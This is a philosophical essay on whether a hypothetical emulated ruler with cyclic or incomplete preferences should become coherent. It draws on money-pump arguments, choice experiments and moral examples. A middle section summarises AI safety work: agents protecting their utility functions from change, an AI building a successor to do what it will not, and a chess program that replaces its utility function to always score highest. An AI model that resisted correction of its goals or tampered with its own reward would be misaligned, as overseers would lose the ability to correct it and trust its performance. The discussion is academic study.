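A ruler that lost nothing by being inconsistent might still want to be coherent because it thought incoherence irrational. The philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. He thinks we should decide what to believe by considering what is likely to be true, and a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. A ruler could make a similar argument about its preferences, since coherent preferences can still be cruel.

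The philosopher John Broome is convinced that we ought to be consistent, but he has not found a satisfactory argument for this. Other philosophers have tried to supply one by scoring beliefs for accuracy. Suppose a true belief scores 1 and a false one scores −2. Someone who believes both that it will rain tomorrow and that it won't scores −1 whatever the weather. Someone who holds neither scores 0, so holding both is always worse.

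That reason to avoid inconsistency doesn't support every consistent alternative. Someone who believes only that it will rain is consistent, but scores −2 if it stays dry, which is worse than believing both that it will rain and that it won't. Similarly, if a ruler cycled through three policies, its subjects would live under the worst one about a third of the time. If the ruler became consistent by ranking that policy first, they might live under it permanently.

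The ruler could also remove a cycle from its preferences without becoming coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then drops its preference for C over A, so that it can no longer rank them. Its preferences still violate completeness and transitivity, but they no longer contain a strict cycle. By Petersen's result, nobody could then force it into a sure loss if it foresaw the offers it would receive. So a ruler that wants to avoid forced losses has a reason to remove the cycle, but that aim alone gives it no reason to satisfy all four axioms.

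Some people simply like the idea of having consistent values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anti-realists, who think that no moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, should work out a consistent ethical system when they could do whatever seems right in each case. He is dissatisfied with two possible answers, a brute preference for consistency and the wish to avoid money pumps. A ruler might still have this brute preference, which would give it some reason to make its values more consistent, but it would have to weigh the preference against whatever it would give up to satisfy it.

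### Blocking trades, rewriting preferences or handing over power

The ruler could respond to a cycle in its preferences by adopting a rule that blocks bad trades, rewriting those preferences, or giving final power to a successor with coherent preferences.

| Response | Does the ruler still prefer C to A? | Why does the trade not happen? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against the trade | Yes | The ruler refuses something it wants |
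| A rewrite that ranks A first | No | The ruler prefers to keep A |
| A successor that ranks A first | Yes | The successor prefers A, and the ruler no longer decides |

An observer would see the same refusal whether the ruler followed the rule, rewrote its values or installed a successor, but the last two would replace the values that guide decisions.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, notes the longstanding objection to money-pump arguments that an agent can avoid exploitation without correcting the irrationality that makes it exploitable. He argues that this objection also works against a newer version of the pump that its proponents designed to avoid it. If he is right, a ruler that only wanted to stop losing money could adopt a rule against the losing trades and keep its preferences. It would need another reason to change them, such as the frustration of always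 wanting something other than what it has.

A ruler that found it repugnant to edit its own mind might prefer to hand power to a successor. Similarly, Omohundro thinks an AI designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code might build another agent to do what it could not do itself. But handing over power wouldn't spare the ruler any difficult choices, because it would have to choose a consistent ranking for the successor, as it would for a rewrite of its own mind.

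The ruler would also have to decide whether to keep a veto over its successor. If it could overrule the successor at any time, its cyclic preferences would still determine the outcome, but without a veto it might spend a very long time wanting to change a government it no longer controlled. In the table, for example, the successor keeps A while the old ruler still wants C.

### Which preferences should judge the change

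An agent that cares about its present goals has a reason not to replace them. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against what it used to care about. For this reason, he expects a system with a utility function to protect that function from change.

He allows a few unusual exceptions. For example, an agent facing an enemy might give itself a real desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm itself, and let the enemy see this desire, which could deter an attack. A ruler with hostile neighbours might do the same. Even then, it would be changing its goals because its present goals favoured the change.

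*Model-based Utility Functions* makes this condition explicit: the paper (2011) assumes that an agent modifies itself only if the change strictly increases value, and proves that such an agent will leave its utility function alone. In a simplified form, let u be the agent's present utility function and v a proposed replacement. Let F(u) be the future that would result from pursuing u, and F(v) the future that would result from pursuing v. The agent should adopt v only if:

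u(F(v)) > u(F(u))

Both sides of the comparison use the agent's current utility function, u. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows why this is important. It describes a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. By the new function, the program is doing perfectly and has no reason to play chess well. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current utility function.

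*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the assumptions behind the case for preserving goals. One is that the agent evaluates the future by its current utility function, but a ruler with inconsistent preferences has no such function u to put into the formula. Another is that the agent can predict how a change would affect its later behaviour. The ruler might be able to do this, perhaps by trying the change on a copy first. The remaining assumption is that the agent's goals don't themselves favour changing them, but human goals often do. A ruler ashamed of its vindictiveness might want to become more forgiving, and this would not be value drift because the ruler would endorse the change beforehand.

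A ruler that strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can break the cycle by reversing one of these preferences, but it has to decide which. Suppose that after the reversal it would permanently choose its new top option, so that one reversal leads to A, another to B, and the third to C. If it judges the reversals by the futures they lead to, its preferences among them form the same cycle, and whichever one it considers, it prefers another.

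Asking whether the ruler would approve of a rewrite afterwards doesn't help, because it would be equally glad of a rewrite that made it rank A first or one that made it rank B first. The ruler could even make itself indifferent between all possible outcomes. Those preferences would satisfy all four axioms, and it would have no complaint afterwards. To reject that change, it has to rely on what it cares about now.

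The ruler's preferences outside the cycle are the most promising guide to which preference to change. If C would lead to more civil wars than A, and the ruler hates civil war, it has a good reason to reverse its preference for C over A. But it would have that reason even if its preferences weren't cyclic. If its other preferences don't favour any of the three options, they give it a reason to stop switching among them but no reason to stop at A rather than at B or C.

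The ruler might instead look for a compromise. Grace guesses that agents usually end up close to where they started, so that one who values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls would settle on about twelve. That is plausible for prices, which have a middle, but there may be no middle among three forms of government. Grace also describes a couple sitting in a parked car because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both have a reason to end the argument, and they could do so by tossing a coin, but this doesn't make either destination the right one.

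A ruler could toss a coin to settle its preferences too, but the stakes would be much higher, because it might never want to undo the result. Once it had a consistent ranking, it would have the usual reason to protect that ranking, even if the result was bad for its subjects. A rule that blocks bad trades is easier to abandon, since the ruler would still have its old preferences and could return to the question later.

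## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

An inconsistent ruler might not repair its preferences even if it had a good reason to. No experiment can test this on an emulation, but in several experiments researchers have shown living people that their choices break a rule, then let them revise their choices or change their minds about the rule.

### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage went to a symposium in Paris to present a set of axioms for rational choice. During a lunch break, Maurice Allais asked him to choose between the gambles of the Allais pattern. Savage chose gamble 1 over gamble 2 and gamble 4 over gamble 3, which violated one of those axioms.

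Savage later decided that his second choice had been wrong. He considered only tickets 1 to 11, on which both pairs offer the same choice, and found that he preferred the sure prize to a ten-in-eleven chance of a larger one. So he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) quotes his conclusion that he had "corrected an error" and his admission that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers.

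Savage could also have satisfied the axiom by keeping gamble 4 and switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. He chose between the two corrections by asking himself a simpler question, about tickets 1 to 11, that he could answer clearly. A ruler with the Allais pattern could do the same, but one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may have no simpler question to ask.

It's also unclear whether Savage changed his preferences or only overruled them. If he still wanted gamble 4 but refused it on principle, he was in the same position as a ruler that follows a rule against trades it would like to make.

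Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning was sound but deny that it shows outsiders can identify other people's errors. An observer who sees a cycle in someone's preferences knows that at least one preference has to change for the person to become consistent. To know which one, the observer would have to find where the person's thinking went wrong by her own standards. Technicians who could inspect an emulation's simulated brain might have a better chance of finding the mistake, if there was one.

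In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the choices they had made in problems like Allais's, and few changed their answers. The experiment had only 29 subjects and used imaginary money, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the result by modern experimental standards in 2024 and 2025. Their participants read statements that challenged their earlier choices and often stood by those choices. These findings cast doubt on the claim in Kahneman and Tversky's later *Prospect Theory* that people normally correct such inconsistencies when they notice them.

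### Asking people which rules they want to follow

People may resist an argument for an axiom because they disagree with it or because they haven't understood it, and they may give in only because they are embarrassed to contradict an expert. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce these problems by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them that they had broken any. Their 110 subjects were mostly students at Ohio State University.

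In the first stage, subjects looked at 18 rules, drawn as patterns of coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, six were their opposites and six were meaningless. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Its opposite would have given them C. On average, about 85% of subjects chose each axiom and about 10% chose each opposite, so most were not agreeing to whatever they saw.

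In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because they tend to produce violations. Wanting to follow an axiom did not help people follow it. Subjects who had chosen an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third stage, subjects saw each rule they had chosen next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and any of these decisions could determine their pay. Across 468 violations of the axioms, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47%, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. When they had broken one of the opposite rules, they changed their choices in only 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

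| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Give the same answer when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
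| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Changing a payout that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Stochastic dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of a high payout, however high you set the bar | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects either changed both their choices and the rule, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. This happened in 12% of the transitivity cases.

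The high rate of correction for transitivity comes mostly from one easy series of questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix lists the violations by question, and 32 of the 41 come from comparisons between a single gamble and sure payments of $14, $14.50 and so on up to $16.50. If someone takes $14.50 over the gamble but the gamble over $15, her choices form a cycle, because she prefers $15 to $14.50. Almost anyone would regard that as a mistake, and subjects changed their choices to remove the cycle in 22 of the 32 cases.

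Only nine violations were cycles among three different gambles, the kind that regret can produce. Subjects changed a choice in five of these cases, dropped transitivity in two, and did nothing in two. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the kind of cycle that would matter most to a ruler.

### Why so many conflicts stayed unresolved

Some subjects left conflicts unresolved, keeping choices that broke an axiom they still said they wanted to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many of them were tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise violations of a given axiom and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice instead of using a rule cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is too large a change to put down to chance.

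They also asked subjects whether they would pay $1 to reconsider choices that broke an axiom. Forty-six percent would do so for at least one axiom, while the rest preferred to keep the dollar. The average subject earned about $14, so a dollar was a noticeable part of the total.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people on independence and its opposite. People who had chosen independence and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, and the rate was the same for those who had chosen its opposite and broken that. Because the opposite rule is absurd, the matching rates make it hard to treat the first as evidence that people respect independence. Many of those who chose the opposite had done badly on questions that tested whether they understood the instructions, so some were probably confused.

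The online participants also answered ten questions designed to measure how well they reflect before answering. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% vs. 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% vs. 30%). This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that an emulation would favor independence more if it could think more carefully.

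One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling, and eventually changed all of them to follow it. This person may have had no firm preference in those cases. A ruler might find it much easier to follow a rule where it has no firm preference than to reverse a strong one.

### Whether the finding holds for every axiom

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and obtained the same overall results. They then tested, for each axiom, whether people revised their choices to fit it more readily than to fit its opposite. People did so only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four axioms, they found no robust evidence that people regarded their violations as mistakes.

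Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. It confirmed the original results, with smaller effects. The transitivity finding has no such confirmation and still rests on the 41 violations in the first experiment.

Their negative results also call for some caution. Subjects who broke the consistency axiom corrected themselves 79% of the time, the highest rate for any axiom. But there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare this with, so the data could hardly have shown a difference even if there was one.

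Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to correct violations of the more complicated axioms because they can't see what is wrong, even after an explanation. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involve mixing gambles. Results from Herweg and colleagues fit this explanation well. About half of their subjects violated stochastic dominance at least once when the display matched each payout to a range of numbers that a computer might draw. Another 112 subjects faced the same gambles with the payouts simply listed in increasing order, and none violated it. Clearer briefings might remove some of a ruler's inconsistencies without changing its values.

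Further support comes from Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, who asked people about investing their retirement savings and presented the same decisions in different ways. Some versions described a risk in a single step and others split it into several. After answering the versions separately, respondents saw them together and were told where their answers disagreed, without being told any general axiom. On average, they revised their answers towards what independence requires.

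Complexity is a less convincing explanation of why participants in Slovic and Tversky's study, and later in Humphrey and Kruse's, often kept their choices after reading the case against those choices. People may find it easier to accept that two descriptions are of the same decision than to accept that a prize they would have received under either gamble should not affect their choice. If so, a ruler would be more likely to correct framing dependence than the Allais pattern.

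### Mistakes or deliberate violations

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and got nearly the opposite result. Their main experiment, at the University of Bonn, had 237 subjects. It tested transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same prizes with the same odds, but it did not test independence.

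They called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. With four axioms for each subject, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them the subject never violated the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was hard to interpret. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For transitivity, 30 of 41 cases (73%) were intentional.

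Several differences between the experiments could have caused this:

- Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed the axioms with absurd rules, which may have made the axioms look better by comparison. Herweg and colleagues left the absurd rules out, and the share of subjects who chose transitivity was 68% instead of 83%.
- Nielsen and Rehbeck called the axioms "rules" and informed subjects that their choices were inconsistent with them. Herweg and colleagues called them "choice assistants" and only pointed out which gamble the assistant would have picked.
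- Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects reviewed one violation at a time. In the Bonn experiment, subjects reviewed all their choices related to an axiom together, including those that agreed with it, so a subject could see that she had gone against the axiom repeatedly.
- The Bonn experiment's main displays matched up what two gambles would pay on the same draw, so subjects could see when they might regret a choice.
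- Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had chosen an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never wanted the axiom.

Herweg and colleagues tested the 112 additional subjects with Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer display, and the intentional share for transitivity was even higher, at 83%, so the display does not explain the difference.

The choice of whom to count explains much more. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not initially chosen transitivity, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43%. They argue for including everyone, because a person who declines an axiom, violates it and then changes nothing seems to be violating it on purpose.

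That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and trusts herself to follow it has little reason to let it choose for her. In about 70% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the subject declined the axiom at the start and never changed that answer. Some of these subjects were surely rejecting the axiom, but others may have just wanted to make their own choices and finish a 90-minute session. The other 30% are better evidence of deliberate violation, because those subjects first accepted the axiom and then dropped it.

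The two experiments' results may hardly differ for cycles among three gambles. Without Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions about sure payments, seven of their violations of transitivity ended in a clear decision. Five subjects changed a choice and two dropped the axiom, so about 29% of these violations would count as intentional. The comparable figure from Bonn is 43%, but with so few cases, chance could easily account for the difference.

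### How far the results apply to a ruler

These experiments suggest that people don't automatically correct every inconsistency they notice. Some participants corrected their choices, some rejected the axiom, and many did neither. An emulation of one of these people would presumably react as that person did, at least at first. The choice of whose brain to emulate as ruler might therefore matter a good deal, although nobody has tested whether people who seek power react differently from students.

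Inconsistent choices between gambles were also unusually easy to correct. Everyone in the experiments preferred more money to less, so a person who took $14.50 over a gamble and the gamble over $15 could see that their choices were inconsistent. A ruler with cyclic preferences among three ways of organising a society would have no agreed measure like money for comparing them. It might also feel more strongly about the options than people feel about a few dollars, and so be less willing to change its preferences to satisfy an axiom.

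The stakes could also have the opposite effect. A student who leaves a conflict unresolved loses very little, whereas a ruler that kept changing policy could waste a large part of its resources. People who lose money to a money pump quickly learn to give answers that nobody can exploit. But the subjects in these experiments lost nothing to a pump, so their situation was closer to that of a ruler nobody is exploiting.

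An emulated ruler would also have far more time than the subjects, who had an hour or so and seem to have become less willing to revise as they got tired. The ruler could return to a conflict after a century, or have a rested copy consider it. It would probably leave fewer conflicts unresolved because of fatigue, but it might resolve them by dropping the axiom. The more reflective online participants did that about as often as they changed their choices.

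The results also depended on how the experimenters presented the inconsistencies. The names given to the rules, what they were shown alongside and the order of review may all have affected whether people regarded a violation as a mistake. A ruler would face the same problem if advisers pointed out its inconsistencies. An adviser who wanted the ruler to drop a preference could describe it as a breach of a rule the ruler had accepted, while one who wanted the preference kept could remind the ruler of what it might regret.

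The biggest gap is that subjects in these experiments could change their answers but not edit their own minds. Both experiments also ended too soon to show whether subjects would have chosen differently the following week. Savage still felt drawn to his first answers when he wrote his book. The closest subjects came to giving up control was letting a rule choose between gambles they had not seen. Most were willing to do that for transitivity, but the rule would have made only one choice for them, with at most $30 at stake in Ohio and €60 in Bonn. Their willingness is weak evidence of whether a ruler would permanently rewrite what it wanted.

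## What the ruler would give up in becoming coherent

Participants in the revision experiments could repair an inconsistency by changing an answer about a few dollars, whereas an emulated ruler would be changing what it wanted for everyone it governed. Some of its inconsistent preferences would be mistakes it would hardly miss, but others would be commitments that many people admire, such as refusing to put a price on a life or tossing a coin to avoid favouring anyone. The axioms of expected utility theory do not distinguish between such commitments and mistakes.

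### Which preference to reverse

A ruler that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences.

| Preference the ruler reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

With more options, the ruler might try to change as few preferences as possible. If it draws an arrow from the better option to the worse one for each preference, any cycle appears as a loop of arrows. A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no loops. Reversing those arrows instead of removing them also eliminates the loops. The same method can rank teams after a tournament by finding the order under which the fewest results count as upsets.

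The smallest repair may still be one that the ruler would hate. Suppose it has captured some rebels. It would rather pardon them than execute them, because it dislikes killing. It prefers execution to exile, since exiles can come back with an army, and to life imprisonment, which it considers crueller. But it prefers both exile and imprisonment to a pardon, because it thinks rebellion should be punished.

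These five preferences form two loops, and both include the preference for pardon over execution. Reversing that one preference makes the ruler consistent, with execution as its first choice. Keeping the preference for pardon would mean reversing two others. So a method that reverses as few preferences as possible would reverse this one, however strongly the ruler felt about it.

The search also gets harder as the number of options grows. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and no known method is fast for every large case. There may be several smallest sets of reversals, as in the cycle of three, where reversing any one preference removes the cycle.

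### Counting how often copies agree

An emulation offers a way to break ties. Technicians could start many fresh copies from the same saved state, ask each copy one question and count the answers. Suppose 90% of the copies choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 55% choose C over A. (This assumes that the emulation includes some of the random noise of a living brain. Otherwise identical copies in identical conditions would all answer alike.)

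The majority for C over A is the weakest. Reversing it gives the order A, B, C, which contradicts 10% of the answers to the first question, 30% to the second and 55% to the third, or about 32% of all answers. The order C, A, B contradicts about 42%, and B, C, A contradicts 55%.

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose a general version of this method. For each choice a person makes, they count the available options that a proposed ranking puts above the one she chose, and they look for the ranking with the lowest total. Choosing the option ranked worst of ten adds nine to the total, whereas an older method, which looks for the smallest set of choices to discard, would count it as one error.

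They also prove that their method finds a person's true ranking if she chooses the better of any two available options more often than the worse one. This condition holds for someone who has a stable ranking and makes random mistakes. It can fail for someone who overlooks good options, such as a ruler whose advisers kept them out of sight. Lu and Netzer extended the result to shoppers with infinitely many possible baskets, and found that only some models of imperfect choice meet the condition their result requires.

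The copies' answers fail the condition too. Each of the six possible orders has at least one pair in which most copies chose the lower-ranked option. The copies also can't be switching between consistent orders, because 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.45 is 1.15, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 1. So the theorem gives no reason to think that A, B, C was the ruler's real ranking, and the method finds the closest consistent order whether or not a true one exists.

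Different methods can also disagree about the same choices. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, applied to 100 decisions, someone chooses x over y 49 times, y over z 49 times, z over x once, and y once when all three are available. Their method ranks x first, y second and z third, and treats the last two choices as errors. A rival method ranks one option above another if she never chose the second when the first was available. She never chose x when z was available, so it ranks z above x.

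Even if every method agreed, it is unclear why the frequency of a choice should measure its importance. A traveller might choose a window seat on 95 flights out of 100 and be almost evenly divided over whether to switch off a dying parent's life support, but it would be strange to conclude that she cares more about the seat. If the ruler chooses one side only slightly more often than the other, it may hardly care, or it may care a great deal about both.

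The ruler could weight each majority by how much it thinks is at stake. A leads B by 80 percentage points, B leads C by 40 and C leads A by 10. If the ruler gives these majorities weights of 1, 3 and 10 respectively, the weighted leads are 80, 120 and 100. The preference for A over B now has the smallest lead, so the ruler would reverse it and rank B first. But the ruler would have to choose the weights, and its judgements of importance might be no more consistent than its preferences.

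The percentages also depend on when the technicians save the ruler's state. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. A ruler's saved state would include its mood and appetite, so agreement among thousands of copies of a hungry ruler would reflect their shared hunger rather than a stable preference.

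### Values beyond price

Many people would refuse to put a weight on some of their values. In a 2000 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of an administrator who chose the boy after long thought than of one who chose him at once. When the choice was between two sick boys, people thought better of an administrator who took his time.

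A ruler that puts lives above any amount of money can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but it violates continuity. To satisfy that axiom as well, it would have to give every value a finite utility. Suppose prosperity has a utility of 1, stagnation 0.7 and some atrocity −1,000,000. The ruler should then replace stagnation with a policy that leads to the atrocity with probability p, and otherwise to prosperity, whenever:

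(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1,000,000) > 0.7

This holds for any p below about 3 in 10 million. A worse atrocity would lower the acceptable risk, but never to zero.

The ruler could reject the continuity axiom and keep the values it won't trade for any amount of something else. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences which satisfy the other axioms can still be represented mathematically, by several utilities ranked in order of priority instead of one. The ruler would compare policies first by their risk of atrocity and consider prosperity only to break ties. Money-pump arguments are weak against this position because the ruler gets some extra safety for every payment.

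However, ties would almost never occur, because nearly every policy slightly changes the risk of an atrocity. A ruler that took its priorities literally would spend everything on tiny reductions in that risk, and its subjects might go hungry. Most people avoid this by ignoring very small risks, but the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that a cut-off creates a new inconsistency. Suppose the ruler permits any policy with less than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. It would permit two independent policies with a 4% chance each, but reject them as a package because their combined chance is 7.8%.

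Some of these values may be less absolute than their holders believe. Tetlock has argued that people often accept a trade-off they would normally find outrageous if someone describes it in more acceptable terms, such as saving other lives. If the ruler's sacred values were like that, specifying how much of other goods it would accept in exchange for them would mostly make explicit the trade-offs it already made. If the ruler would in fact refuse every such trade, making it coherent in this way would remove that refusal.

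### Options the ruler refuses to compare

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that refusing to compare things can be part of a commitment. Someone who asks how much money would make up for losing a friend is not much of a friend. Raz thinks that neither friendship nor money is worth more than the other, and that they are not equal in value either.

A ruler with this attitude violates completeness. To repair its preferences, it would have to name the sum or decide that no sum was enough. Either way, it would make the comparison that Raz thinks a friend refuses to make. If it also could not rank any of ten projects against any other, it could fill those gaps with any of 3,628,800 consistent rankings without ties.

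More intelligence might not reveal which ranking was right. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.

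Those facts may still not determine which option is better overall. If they don't, Infante and colleagues see no principle of reasoning that SuperReasoner would break by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. If rationality did require complete preferences, SuperReasoner would have to construct the missing one, "arbitrarily if necessary". An emulated ruler with a greatly improved mind might likewise invent a preference while thinking it had discovered one.

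Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks some of these apparent gaps are cases of what she calls parity, where two options are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative, since a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo. Chang imagines a series of artists, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo to a painter with no talent. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last painter. She thinks a small difference in creativity can't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

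Chang's argument is disputed, because a series of small steps can lead from a clear case to an unclear one without any obvious break. Even if she is right, a ruler that considered two options on a par would violate completeness as expected utility theory defines it, and a repair would force it to choose a ranking. Refusals to compare are still among the easiest commitments to defend, because a ruler whose preferences have gaps but no cycles need not be forced into losses if it foresees the offers it will get.

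### Fair lotteries

Suppose the ruler has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, Ann and Bob. The ruler is indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob, but would rather toss a coin than do either. The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to argue against applying the independence axiom to social decisions.

Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the medicine and B the outcome in which Bob does. If A ~ B, independence allows us to mix both sides with B in equal proportions:

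½A + ½B ~ ½B + ½B

The right side is just B, so the ruler must be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the medicine directly to Bob. After this repair, the ruler would pay nothing for a coin toss and could give every scarce good to the person whose name came first alphabetically.

Leaving the preference alone also seems to cause trouble. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She tosses a coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail, so she should toss again. If the mother cares only about who gets the treat, and always prefers a toss to a direct gift, she will never hand it over.

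The natural answer is that Benjamin has already had his chance. Giving Abigail the treat without a toss would be unfair to him, but if he loses a fair toss he has no complaint. "Abigail gets the treat" therefore describes two different outcomes. Suppose the fair one has a utility of 1 and the unfair one 0.9. The toss is then worth 1 and a direct gift 0.9, so the mother prefers to toss, and once she has tossed she has no reason to toss again. Her preferences satisfy independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two unfair gifts.

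### Cycles built from small steps

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that some cycles come from sound moral judgements. Their examples use a series of pains, as in this version with invented numbers. Someone must suffer either two years of torture or a pain that is 10% milder and lasts six years. Many people would choose the two years. The next choice is between the six-year pain and one that is 10% milder again and lasts eighteen years, and the series continues in this way.

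After 30 steps, the pain is about 4% as intense as the torture, perhaps like a slight headache, and lasts about 400 trillion years. If the shorter pain is better at every step, transitivity implies that two years of torture is better than the very long headache. Rachels and Temkin think the headache is better. Adding that judgement to the other 30 completes a cycle.

Reversing any one of the 31 judgements would break this cycle, so finding the smallest feedback arc set doesn't determine which one to reverse. A ruler that reversed the last judgement would prefer torture to a long enough headache, a view accepted by people who add up suffering. A ruler that reversed one of the others would hold that, at some point on the scale, a slightly milder pain was better even if it lasted three times as long. People who think that severe pain differs in kind from mild pain accept something like this.

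Temkin suggests a more radical answer, that "better than" may not be transitive. On his view, different factors can matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when two pains are about equally intense, but it may not matter when one is torture and the other a headache. Tversky gave a similar explanation for the cycles in people's choices between his gambles.

Critics reply that nobody can imagine 400 trillion years of anything, so the last judgement deserves little trust. That is a good reason to doubt it, but most of the steps also involve lengths of time that nobody can imagine. A ruler could have a copy live through a few centuries of mild pain and report back, though this would be cruel and would test only the first few steps.

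In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, published in 1990, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference in pain between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would give it all back to return to 0.

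A ruler could do something similar to its subjects by passing a thousand laws, each of which increased security and reduced freedom by an amount that nobody noticed. To make its preferences transitive, it would have to refuse one of these laws even though nobody would notice the loss of freedom. Refusing could make sense, because if setting 1,000 hurts more than setting 0, some neighbouring settings must differ in how much they hurt, even if the man can't tell which. Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, although he would still prefer to go one setting further when he got there.

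### Promises and prohibitions

A ranking of outcomes can't account for promises, because whether someone must keep a promise depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the ruler has promised a province its independence and then finds that everyone would be slightly better off if the province stayed. The ruler lets the province go because of the promise, but would otherwise have kept the province. If "independent" and "not independent" are the only outcomes, the promise reverses how the ruler ranks them.

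A prohibition against killing works the same way. The ruler may refuse to execute an innocent prisoner to stop a mob from killing five people, yet choose to rescue five people from a flood rather than one. If we describe outcomes only by the number of deaths, the ruler prefers five deaths to one in the first case but one to five in the second, so it has no single preference relation for the axioms to apply to.

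If the ruler repaired this inconsistency by ranking outcomes by deaths alone, it would execute the prisoner. A similar repair would lead it to break any promise whenever doing so had slightly better results. Its subjects could then no longer rely on anything it said, and nobody could hold it to its word.

Duties can also produce something that resembles a cycle, as in cases the philosopher Frances Kamm discussed in the 1980s. I may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to give a stranger a kidney. I may also spend a pleasant afternoon at home instead of giving the kidney, because nobody has a duty to make such a large sacrifice. But I may not break my promise just to spend a pleasant afternoon at home. A ruler that turned these judgements into preferences would prefer the donation to the lunch, the afternoon to the donation and the lunch to the afternoon.

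Anyone who wants to keep all three judgements can reply that the judgements are about what is allowed and need not match preferences. Someone may be free to keep a kidney and still prefer to give it. A second reply is that staying at home breaks a promise only if the lunch was possible, so the afternoon at home is a different outcome in the two comparisons, just as winning the treat after a fair toss differs from receiving it as a favour.

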